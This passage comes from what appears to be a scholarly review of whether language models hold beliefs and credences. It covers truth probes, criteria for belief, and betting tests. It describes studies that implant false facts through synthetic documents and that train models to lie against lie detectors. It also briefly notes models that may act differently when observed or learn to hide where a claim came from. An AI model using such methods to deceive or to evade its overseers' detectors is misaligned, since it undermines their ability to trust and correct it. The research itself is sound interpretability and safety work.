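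(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The left-hand term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The right-hand term is small when one of the scores is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving every statement 0.5. The idea is that a model that represents a claim as true should represent its negation as false, so a probe fitted to this pattern may find the model's beliefs even where they are mistaken.

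The method could at best reveal outright beliefs. The penalty is 0.16 for a probe that gives a pair scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for one that gives 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme scores even if the model is unsure.

Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80 per cent, and their probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But when Levinstein and Herrmann used the method on LLaMA 30b with simple facts and their negations, the probes had very low penalties but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, no better than chance. Most had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones. Those scores add up to almost exactly 1, as the method requires, but they don't depend on whether the statements are true.

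Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide which statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the same adjustment, but it didn't work. They accept that a better adjustment might work, but argue that consistency could never be enough, because other pairs of probabilities also add up to 1. One such pair is the probability that a claim is true and widely believed, and the probability that it is either false or not widely believed. A probe could therefore be perfectly consistent while tracking what most people believe.

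Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that there is still no lie detector for language models. They leave open whether models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question that better probes might help to answer.

### Four requirements for a belief

In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements. The better a representation meets each one, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

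**Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.

This applies only to a limited set of statements, so it doesn't rule out false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. You start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, and use this to work out what her words mean. You don't assume she is right about monetary policy, and once you understand her, you may discover that she has many false beliefs about it.

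Someone who has checked kitchen scales with known weights doesn't conclude that they are broken when a bag labelled "1 kg" weighs 900 grams. In the same way, researchers can check a probe on "Paris is in France" and then use it on the claim about the Great Wall. A good result on easy statements isn't enough, though, because the probe must also work the same way on that claim.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, because developers could train a model on text that deceived it about almost everything. The two rejected the idea because reasonableness is much harder to test and because true beliefs, rather than reasonable ones, would explain a model's success. They allow that reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially made text. Anthropic has described experiments that use such text to implant false facts.

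To be coherent, the representation should be more or less consistent and extend to combinations of statements. If a model represents "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as true, it should represent "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon" as true and "The Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon" as false. The earlier probes clearly failed to meet this requirement.

Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd. So coherence provides evidence about a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. But this evidence is too weak on its own, as the probes that detected negation showed.

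**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work across different subjects. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use a probe trained on statements about cities and whales to read a model's beliefs about walls. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between plain and negated statements.

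Uniformity is more about our ability to find beliefs than about belief itself. A model that stored its views about geography and arithmetic in different ways could still be wrong about both. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and that what counts as uniform will change as researchers get better at reading activations.

**Use.** The model should tend to use the representation as a belief when it works out what to write. Researchers test this by changing the representation and checking how the model's output changes. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of two record players to buy to save money, one costing $50 and the other $75. Normally it recommends the $50 one. If researchers push its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" and it then recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper",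 that is evidence that it uses the representation.

Beliefs are harder to test for than grammar, because researchers may not know how a change of belief should affect a model's answer. The effect depends on what the model is trying to do. A model trying to tell the truth about the Great Wall and one trying to deceive people about it would both benefit from an accurate belief, but they would give opposite answers.

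The four requirements don't include truth being the standard for the model's states. A representation in a model that has only been pre-trained might therefore meet all four, but Hofweber and colleagues would still deny that it was a belief.

### Testing the requirements together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for representations that meet all four criteria. They trained simple probes on activations from the main stream of numbers that every layer of the model adds to, and on activations from single attention heads, which are small components that move information from one word to another.

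Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models met the accuracy requirement well. Changing the models' activations along the directions found by the probes reliably changed the models' behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Results from single attention heads were especially encouraging. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, on which a belief is whatever plays a certain basic role.

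This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, but coherence matters a great deal for showing that a particular belief is false. If a probe marked both "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and its negation as true, it would be hard to tell whether the model believed a falsehood, had contradictory beliefs, or had no belief about the wall that the probe could detect.

A model might not use everything a probe can read from its activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied Google's model Gemma in gambling tasks where earlier gains or losses might or might not count as final. A probe could read this difference from the activations, even for new prompts, but changing the activations along the same direction didn't reliably change how much risk the model took. Similarly, in *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), pushing a model along a "belief axis", which reflects how it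 assesses a problem, left its final solutions unchanged. Neither study was about whether simple factual statements are true, so they don't contradict Mendozza and Søgaard, but they show why researchers have to test separately whether a model uses what a probe can read.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) describes an internal state that affects a model's behaviour and isn't just a measure of truth. Models sometimes retract a wrong answer they have just given, but often they don't, even when their replies to other questions show that they have the right information. Yang found that models retract an answer only when their activations mark it as incorrect at the time. Changing those activations to mark an answer as incorrect made the models more likely to check it and retract it. So the state can be wrong about the answer and still explain what the model does next, as one would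 expect of a false belief.

Ross and Schroeder say that a believer tends to treat a proposition as true in reasoning, and the use requirement comes closest to this. It is the only one that requires the representation to affect what the system does. An encyclopedia could meet the accuracy and coherence requirements, and its index could meet the uniformity requirement.

Even so, a model can use a representation without having the disposition Ross and Schroeder have in mind, which has to operate by default in many kinds of task. Suppose researchers push a model's representation of the Great Wall claim towards "false", and the model stops answering "True" when asked whether the claim is true. This shows only that the representation affects one kind of answer.

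### Does behaviour have to come first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that researchers are looking for beliefs in the wrong place. They repeat the worry that a probe for truth may instead detect something like "widely believed by experts", but their main objection is that probes are too crude to distinguish belief from acceptance.

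To accept something in this sense is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. The defence lawyer who planned a trial on the assumption that her client was innocent accepted that he was. Her assumption guided what she did, she kept it consistent with her other plans, and she could have made similar assumptions about any subject. A state like hers in a language model might meet all four requirements. But the difference between acceptance and belief matters for correctness, because someone who merely accepts a falsehood isn't necessarily mistaken.

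Philosophers distinguish belief, which should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, from acceptance, which depends on what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by observing models in many different conversations. Researchers could vary the requests, the tools a model can use, how much of the earlier conversation it has available, and even its training.

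Friedman and Duede take an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce electric fields to find things in the dark, and they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists studied how the fish respond by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals resemble communication from other fish, and that prey produces narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think that researchers who study a model's activations without first studying its behaviour may miss just as much.

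The best reply is that behaviour is fragile too, and that each kind of evidence can correct the other. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, so no clever wording will reveal what the model really thinks. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that models can give the same answer to a question every time and then change it when the context changes slightly. Training a model to behave honestly may even make the behavioural evidence worse. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) warns that such training could reward a model for passing tests of deception instead of being honest.

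Friedman and Duede accept some of this. They note that models often give misleading accounts of what they are doing, and may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. They also say that work on activations is worth doing, as long as nobody treats it as the main part of the explanation.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested how much researchers can learn from activations alone. Cooney trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Detectors that used activations worked reasonably well on models that were only told to lie, but much worse on the trained models. A detector that used the written reasoning was still right about 82 per cent of the time, with lies and honest answers weighted equally.

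This partly supports Friedman and Duede. But Cooney chose models whose beliefs were visible in their written reasoning, and acknowledges that this gave an advantage to the detector that read that reasoning. That detector might also fail on a model that didn't write down what it believed. Cooney concludes that existing lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

Friedman and Duede are right that the four requirements don't rule out acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time, though they suggest that new information in a conversation shouldn't generally make a model drop them. Requiring stability would help, and researchers could test for it with both probes and behaviour. For example, they could ask a model to write a story in which astronauts admire the Great Wall from the Moon, and run a probe before,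 during and after the story. If the score for "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" rises only during the story, the probe is probably detecting what the model accepts for the moment. If the score is high throughout, and the model also lists the wall among the sights for a real Moon mission, the model is much more likely to be mistaken about the wall.

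## A model trained to accept something false

Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350 °F (177 °C). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to accept that the right temperature is 450 °F (232 °C). Nobody knows beforehand whether a model accepts a popular myth like the one about the Great Wall. In this study, the researchers chose the falsehood and could compare the model before and after training, which made it easier to find out whether the model relied on the claim or merely repeated it.

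### Forty thousand documents

The cake temperature was one of 24 false claims, which Slocum and colleagues implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the claims were much harder to accept than others:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
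| Sounds plausible but is technically wrong | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False event from before the model's training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| False event from after the data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

Each claim had a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, because a single false sentence leaves too much open. For example, saying only that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't settle whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. Other language models then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 such documents, about 20 million tokens in all. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict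 the text, much as in pre-training.

They compared this with two methods that require less computation. The first left the model's weights unchanged and stated in its instructions that the claim was true, using the most convincing of 20 versions that the chatbot Claude had written. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as "350" with "450".

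### Repeating the claim or reasoning from it

A model might say "450 °F" whenever someone asks about cakes but not use that figure in other tasks. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks that depend on the temperature without mentioning it. They asked the models to write software for a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

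Here is how the false claim could affect a budget. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens, and a heating element costs $200 and lasts four years at 350 °F but only two at 450 °F. (These numbers are invented.) A user asks how much the bakery should set aside each year for new elements. A model that relies on the implanted claim would reason like this:

1. Cakes need 450 °F.
2. So the ovens run at 450 °F, and each element lasts two years.
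3. So the bakery replaces five elements a year, which costs $1,000.

With the correct temperature, it would replace 2.5 a year on average, at a cost of $500. The model's arithmetic is correct, and its answer of $1,000 is wrong only because it started from a false premise. Merely learning to say "450 °F" would not explain that answer.

Slocum and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The model trained on documents used its implanted claims in most of these tasks, although it was less reliable with claims that contradict basic knowledge. Some effects were remote; for example, the claim about gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Putting the claim in a model's instructions also worked well, but AlphaEdit mostly failed.

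The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as before but was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. So a model can learn to repeat a falsehood without learning to reason from it, and a direct question may not reveal the difference.

### When someone objects

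The model with false instructions and the one with false training behaved much the same until someone challenged the claim. In one test, the researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models that had only read the claim in their instructions often gave it up, while the trained models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent.

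Friedman and Duede worry that a model may accept a claim for the moment without believing it. Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues helps address this worry. They also told an untrained model to pretend that a false claim was true. It answered direct questions as if the claim were true, but did worse when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. The trained models did better under scrutiny, which suggests that they weren't just pretending.

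Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false claims either. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F is common advice but still chose 450 °F.

The gravity model was less consistent. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated it. Someone who saw only its answers to the physics problems would conclude that it believed the law, though it seems to reject the law in other tasks.

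### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model trained to defend a claim might still represent it as false. Slocum and colleagues applied ordinary truth probes to the models' activations, and the probes usually marked the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. But this also happened in models that had only read the claim in their instructions and soon gave it up under pressure. An ordinary probe therefore can't distinguish a belief from something a model is going along with.

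The researchers also tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and added 20 facts that the model already had. To look for any pattern in the activations that separated true from false, they trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false event set after the training data ended and three of the five set before.

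The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that. Their ability to tell the falsehoods apart therefore doesn't show that the model disbelieves them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for doubt more directly. They translated a model's activations into the words they point towards and counted words like "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when they gave the small model Qwen3-8B a false claim in its prompt. After they trained the model on documents about one false claim, the words still appeared for other false claims but not for that one.

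Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every falsehood. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of claims, with each document's claim in a special part of the prompt, and then gave it claims it had never seen. After training on 10,000 claims, it answered simple questions as if a new claim were true, without citing the prompt, 86 per cent of the time. The original model did so only 9 per cent of the time, because it nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a claim. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt in its answers or written reasoning. They warn that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the source without changing what it believes.

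An implanted claim can also pass most behavioural tests and still lack effects one would expect of a belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented a certain kind of cheating as acceptable. The model endorsed this view even when challenged, but the view didn't affect what it learned from later training in the way Jose and Stastny had hoped.

### How firmly models hold ordinary claims

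Three further studies in 2026 asked how firmly models hold claims that nobody had implanted.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that people rarely give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that the Moon landings were real. They pressured eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to abandon these claims. They offered no evidence against the claims themselves, but used some social pressure, such as appeals to trust, and some general arguments that a model can't really know anything.

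Every model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement on at least one path through the conversation. The newer models resisted social pressure better but gave way to the more philosophical arguments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the claims lacked the protection expected of a core belief.

The result shows that models can give way, but not how often, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. They didn't try the same arguments on people. They also acknowledge that a model might be humouring the user when it says that 2 + 2 = 5, although they told the models not to answer hypothetically and didn't count openly hypothetical answers.

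*Illusions of Confidence?* began with 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After the researchers added misleading context, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent. In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis once other speakers in the conversation preferred him.

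The researchers suspected that an answer is more secure if the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. For 2,000 questions they collected about eight related facts each, and gave each answer the score

*f* × (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *f* is how often the model gets the main question right and *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are how often it gets each of the *m* related ones right. If it always gets the main question right, and gets two related ones right 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

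They then took answers that had been perfectly consistent and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. Knowing related facts seemed to help. When other speakers in the conversation interfered, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 18.7 percentage points in the high group, depending on the model, and by 22.6 to 28.8 in the low group.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured something similar from the inside. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure. Their measure extends the Lockean thesis by asking whether a belief's probability stays above the threshold, *t*, when the model takes other statements as given:

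stability of *P* = (number of statements *x* with Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (total number of statements *x*).

The statements *x* are all the other statements in the test that the model doesn't reject. If there are ten, and the probability of "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold given eight of them, its stability is 0.8.

They estimated these probabilities with probes on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". Across 12 models of different sizes, the typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what medicines treat. They then challenged the models repeatedly and compared beliefs of equal probability. The less stable beliefs changed more in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject.

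The threshold is rather low, though. It is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe classed as a belief, and because the probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, it can be as low as about a third. A belief may therefore count as surviving even when its probability is below one half.

### Stable and false

Stability is evidence of belief because suppositions and pretences, like the defence lawyer's assumption about her client, usually end when the task does. If a model still relies on 450 °F after the topic, the company and the wording have all changed, it is probably treating the figure as true by default.

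But a false claim can be just as stable. The formula used by Dies and colleagues doesn't depend on whether *P* is true. A model that kept accepting 450 °F given everything else it accepted would score 1. The training might even help it do so, because 40,000 documents also supply many supporting details about why cakes need a hot oven.

The score in *Illusions of Confidence?* has the opposite limitation, because it counts only correct answers. If the cake model answered "450 °F" every time, it would score 0, the same as a model that gave a different wrong temperature each time. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish a firm false belief from no belief.

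Holding on to a claim isn't always reasonable. The arguments that Sokol and colleagues used contained no evidence about arithmetic, so a believer had no good reason to give up 2 + 2 = 4. But in the debates about implanted claims, the opponent pointed out real contradictions, and a reasonable believer might have changed its mind. A model that resists both kinds of challenge equally well is stubborn. It can still have beliefs, but its errors are harder to correct.

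### Where the error lies

Suppose the cake model believes that cakes should be baked at 450 °F. This belief succeeds by the measure used in training, because it helps the model predict the synthetic documents, but it is wrong about cakes. Whether it counts as incorrect depends on whether the standard is predicting those documents or describing baking accurately.

An implanted false claim can be compared with one of the 20 true claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in the same way, supposing the model had no other source for the true claim.

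| Standard | 450 °F for cakes | Implanted truth |
|---|---|---|
| Function is to fit the training documents | Meets it | Meets it |
| Function is to represent the world | Fails | Meets it |
| The picture used in reasoning should match the world | Fails | Meets it |
| Believe only what you know | Fails | Probably fails |

The two functions come from the earlier dispute about whether training can make truth the standard for a model's states. If a state's function is whatever the latest training favoured it for, the cake model has made no error. Appealing to the developer's purpose doesn't make it an error either, because the researchers wanted the model to accept a falsehood and it did. In the bat case, the raters approved false answers, but they worked for someone who wanted true ones.

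A defender of the other function could reply that a deceiver's purpose doesn't determine whether the victim is mistaken. A conjuror intends the audience to see a coin vanish, but they still misperceive the coin, because their eyes have the function of showing them where things are. Likewise, if the model already had a general capacity for representing the world, the researchers used that capacity to produce an error.

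The comparison with a conjuror is good but incomplete, because a conjuror doesn't change the audience's eyes, whereas training changes the weights on which the model's capacity depends. One could argue that, after enough training, the model's states lose their old function and acquire the function of fitting the documents. But forty thousand documents about cakes, alongside as many ordinary web pages, seem unlikely to have that effect on a model's whole picture of the world.

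On Ross and Schroeder's account, the model's training history doesn't matter. The model uses a picture of the world in which cakes need 450 °F, and that picture is false, so the model is wrong in the same way Sarah was about the sandwich. Their account is harder to apply to the gravity model, which treats its law as true when it solves physics problems but not when it looks for errors in a text. Nothing suggests that higher stakes made it override a belief. Perhaps it is disposed to treat the law as true only for some tasks, and then it is at best unclear whether it believes the law.

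Accepting the false claim also violates the knowledge norm, which is the only one of the four standards that accepting the implanted true claim violates. The researchers could have produced equally convincing documents for a false claim, and the model would probably have accepted that instead. The model is right about the true claim by luck, much as Petra was right about the time when she trusted a stopped clock. People who think a belief only has to be true to be correct will find no fault with the model's acceptance of the true claim.

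### A cook with a false textbook

Suppose Ines learns to bake from a textbook that gives 450 °F for every cake, which the publisher knew was false. Ines believes it, and if a bakery asked her for a maintenance budget, she would make the same mistake as the model. Most people would blame the publisher for deliberately misleading her, but her belief is still incorrect. It is therefore hard to argue that the model can't be mistaken just because its trainers intended the result.

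Ines will probably discover the error when she follows the textbook and her first cake burns. But the model can write software that sets an oven to 450 °F and get no information about the cake unless someone tells it what happened or connects it to the kitchen.

Ines can also ask who wrote the book. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the apparent reliability of their documents mattered by rewriting them to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. The model accepted the false claims about as readily each time. If Ines believed an anonymous leaflet as readily as a textbook from a famous cookery school, she would have a weaker excuse for her mistake. This criticism may not apply to the model, because training adjusted its weights whether or not it could question the source.

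Ines started with no opinion about cakes, but the model's original training data presumably included thousands of recipes that gave the right temperature. The model is more like an experienced cook who takes a course and comes back convinced that 350 °F is old-fashioned advice. The comparison with a beginner works better for the invented events set after the training data ended, since nothing in that data contradicted them.

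Finally, a bad textbook doesn't change most of Ines's other opinions, such as which rivers exist. But Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on documents about a single false claim made it much worse at judging whether various things were real or fictional. If the training did this to the cake model, some of its apparent confidence in 450 °F may come from being worse at telling fact from fiction.

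## A model offered payoffs: does one degree of belief explain its choices?

A 70-year-old man doesn't smoke and has no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of heart disease. A language model that reads this can't tell whether he has chronic kidney disease, but it can estimate how likely that is, recommend a test or accept a bet. If the model has a degree of belief that he has the disease, that same degree of belief should explain all these responses.

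Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it does. The man comes from one of their prompts.

### What a bet can reveal

Suppose the model is offered a bet in which it wins 9 points if the man has kidney disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. By the same calculation as in Dorst's scoring rule, the model should accept the bet if its credence that he has the disease is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent.

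Smolin and Wilder used four gains, which pick out four thresholds:

| Gain if he has the disease | Accept if credence is above | Expected points with a credence of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 2 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 |
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 |

If the model accepts the 9-point bet, we learn only that its credence is above 10 per cent. If it also declines the 4-point bet, its credence must be between 10 and 20 per cent. If it accepted the 4-point bet and declined the 9-point one, no single credence would explain its choices, because both bets risk the same loss and the 9-point bet offers a larger gain.

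This reasoning assumes that the model is only trying to gain points. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different combinations of probabilities and losses can explain the same choice. A model may recommend a kidney test because it assigns the disease a fairly high probability, or because it assigns a low probability but treats a missed case as a very large loss. Smolin and Wilder therefore stated the stakes in most of their prompts, and also asked for probabilities directly.

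### Sixteen questions about each case

The study used 500 cases from each of three subjects. The kidney cases were patients from a US health survey. The Werewolf cases came from a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The social science cases were experiments where the model had to predict which of two versions of a survey would produce the higher average answer.

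Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 described the same four sets of stakes in three ways. For a threshold of 10 per cent, these were:

- a bet that gains 9 points or loses 1;
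- an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent;
- a statement that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

A model with a credence of 0.15 that follows its instructions should say yes to all three.

The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B).

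### Inferring the hidden number

Models answer with some randomness, so Smolin and Wilder didn't expect any of them to apply a threshold perfectly. They assumed that a model has a hidden degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that a higher *z* makes it more likely to accept. Their formula is easiest to read in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25:

odds of accepting = (odds of *z* / odds of *t*)^*b*

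Here *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to accept or decline, and *b* measures how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose *t* is 0.2 and *b* is 2. The model then accepts with a probability of about 0.75 if *z* is 0.3 and about 0.16 if *z* is 0.1.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *t* and *b* from the model's behaviour instead of assuming that it followed its instructions. They treated the model's stated probability as a noisy measurement of *z* that was correct on average, which set the scale of *z*. They fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the others.

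The formula has to be restrictive, because otherwise a single number could "explain" any set of choices. The digits of 0.1011, for example, could record that a model accepted one bet, declined the next and accepted two more, but nobody would call that number a degree of belief. Requiring a higher *z* to favour acceptance in every bet rules out such encodings. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a pair of hidden numbers, but neither predicted the responses noticeably better.

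### How well one number predicted the responses

The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Suppose a model accepted a bet on one patient and declined the same bet on another. The prediction gets this pair right if it gave the accepted bet the higher chance of being accepted. Guessing would get half of such pairs right, while the predictions for the highly capable models got 80 to 95 per cent right. Their squared error was also 60 to 90 per cent lower than the error from always predicting a model's average response to each question.

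Less capable models were much harder to predict and more sensitive to how a prompt described the stakes. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. They compared three models' thresholds with the instructed ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's.

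In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the subjects and two of the ways of describing the stakes, then predicted choices in the remaining subject under the remaining description. Predictions for the most capable models were still very accurate. This is the best evidence in the study, because habits specific to, say, bets about kidneys couldn't explain that accuracy.

For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. An earlier paper by Khurram Yamin, Wilder and others, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), gave reason for more caution. It tested whether a stated probability captures all the relevant information a model uses in its decisions. If a model gives a group of patients the same 15 per cent probability of being ill, but the ones it chooses to screen are ill more often than the others,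 it has used information that the stated probability leaves out. Stated probabilities often failed this test in medical tasks, though only slightly for the strongest models. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test with *z*, they also found only small failures for highly capable models.

Their results for weaker models may be somewhat too favourable, because they dropped any case in which a model gave an answer they couldn't read. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

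### Different reasoning, different credences

A model generates text partly at random, so it can reason differently about the same patient each time. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per subject, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning and state a probability five times after each passage.

For instance, the model might give probabilities of 21 to 24 per cent after a passage about the man's age, and 9 to 12 per cent after one about his lack of diabetes. (These figures are invented.) In the study, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before them.

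The two models also answered all 16 questions after each of 20 passages. Smolin and Wilder could generally predict a response better from other responses after the same passage than from responses after a different one. But responses after a different passage still helped, so a model's degree of belief seems to depend partly on its weights and partly on the conversation.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view, the entities in two conversations can have credences of 0.1 and 0.2 about the same man without contradiction, just as two doctors can. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives this some support. Researchers found that probabilities collected across separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, but that the stronger models were mostly coherent within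 a single dialogue. Smolin and Wilder's study tests whether one number explains a model's choices about one proposition, so it doesn't test whether the model's credences in different propositions fit together.

### Reading a credence from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber and colleagues propose a method that requires no bets. A token probability is about words and a credence is about a proposition, but a yes-or-no question can connect them. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is it the case that this man has chronic kidney disease?" and finds these probabilities for its reply:

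| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.10 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.45 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.03 |
| Anything else, such as "I can't give medical advice" | 0.40 |

The probability of "Yes" alone would be too low a figure for the credence, because the model might agree in other words. Adding these gives 0.12, which is still too low, because much of the remaining probability belongs to replies that avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore divide the probability of agreeing by the probability of either agreeing or disagreeing:

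credence = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2.

They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. Using only "Yes" and "No" is a convenient approximation, and gives 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18.

The method assumes that the more strongly a model believes something, the more probability it gives to agreeing. But a careful doctor whose credence is 0.2 that the man has kidney disease tells all her colleagues that he probably doesn't, rather than telling one in five that he does. A model trained to give the most likely answer might likewise put 0.99 of its probability on "No" and still accept the 9-point bet. Researchers could check for this by comparing the ratio with the bets a model accepts.

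Hedged answers cause another problem. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies like "I'm quite sure he does" so that they can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same ratio because "probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do. In an extreme case, a model might give "Probably not" a probability of 0.98, and "Yes" and "No" 0.01 each. The ratio would then be 0.5, although the model would almost always say that the man probably isn't ill.

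Keeling and Street add that rewording a question can change the probabilities, even if the meaning stays the same. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is, can also change them. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of "Yes" against "No", so the approximate credence of 0.18 would fall to about 0.05. They suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary choice because models are typically trained at that value.

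A model might also agree too readily, so that the ratio is 0.7 both when a researcher asks whether the man has kidney disease and when she asks whether he is free of it. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model has incoherent credences, which is a fault in the model rather than in their definition, but the model might just tend to say "yes". They also limit the method to "revealed" belief, since it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

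### Being right 80 per cent of the time

If a model has credences, people usually judge them by their calibration. In Keeling and Street's example, a model is calibrated if 80 per cent of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true.

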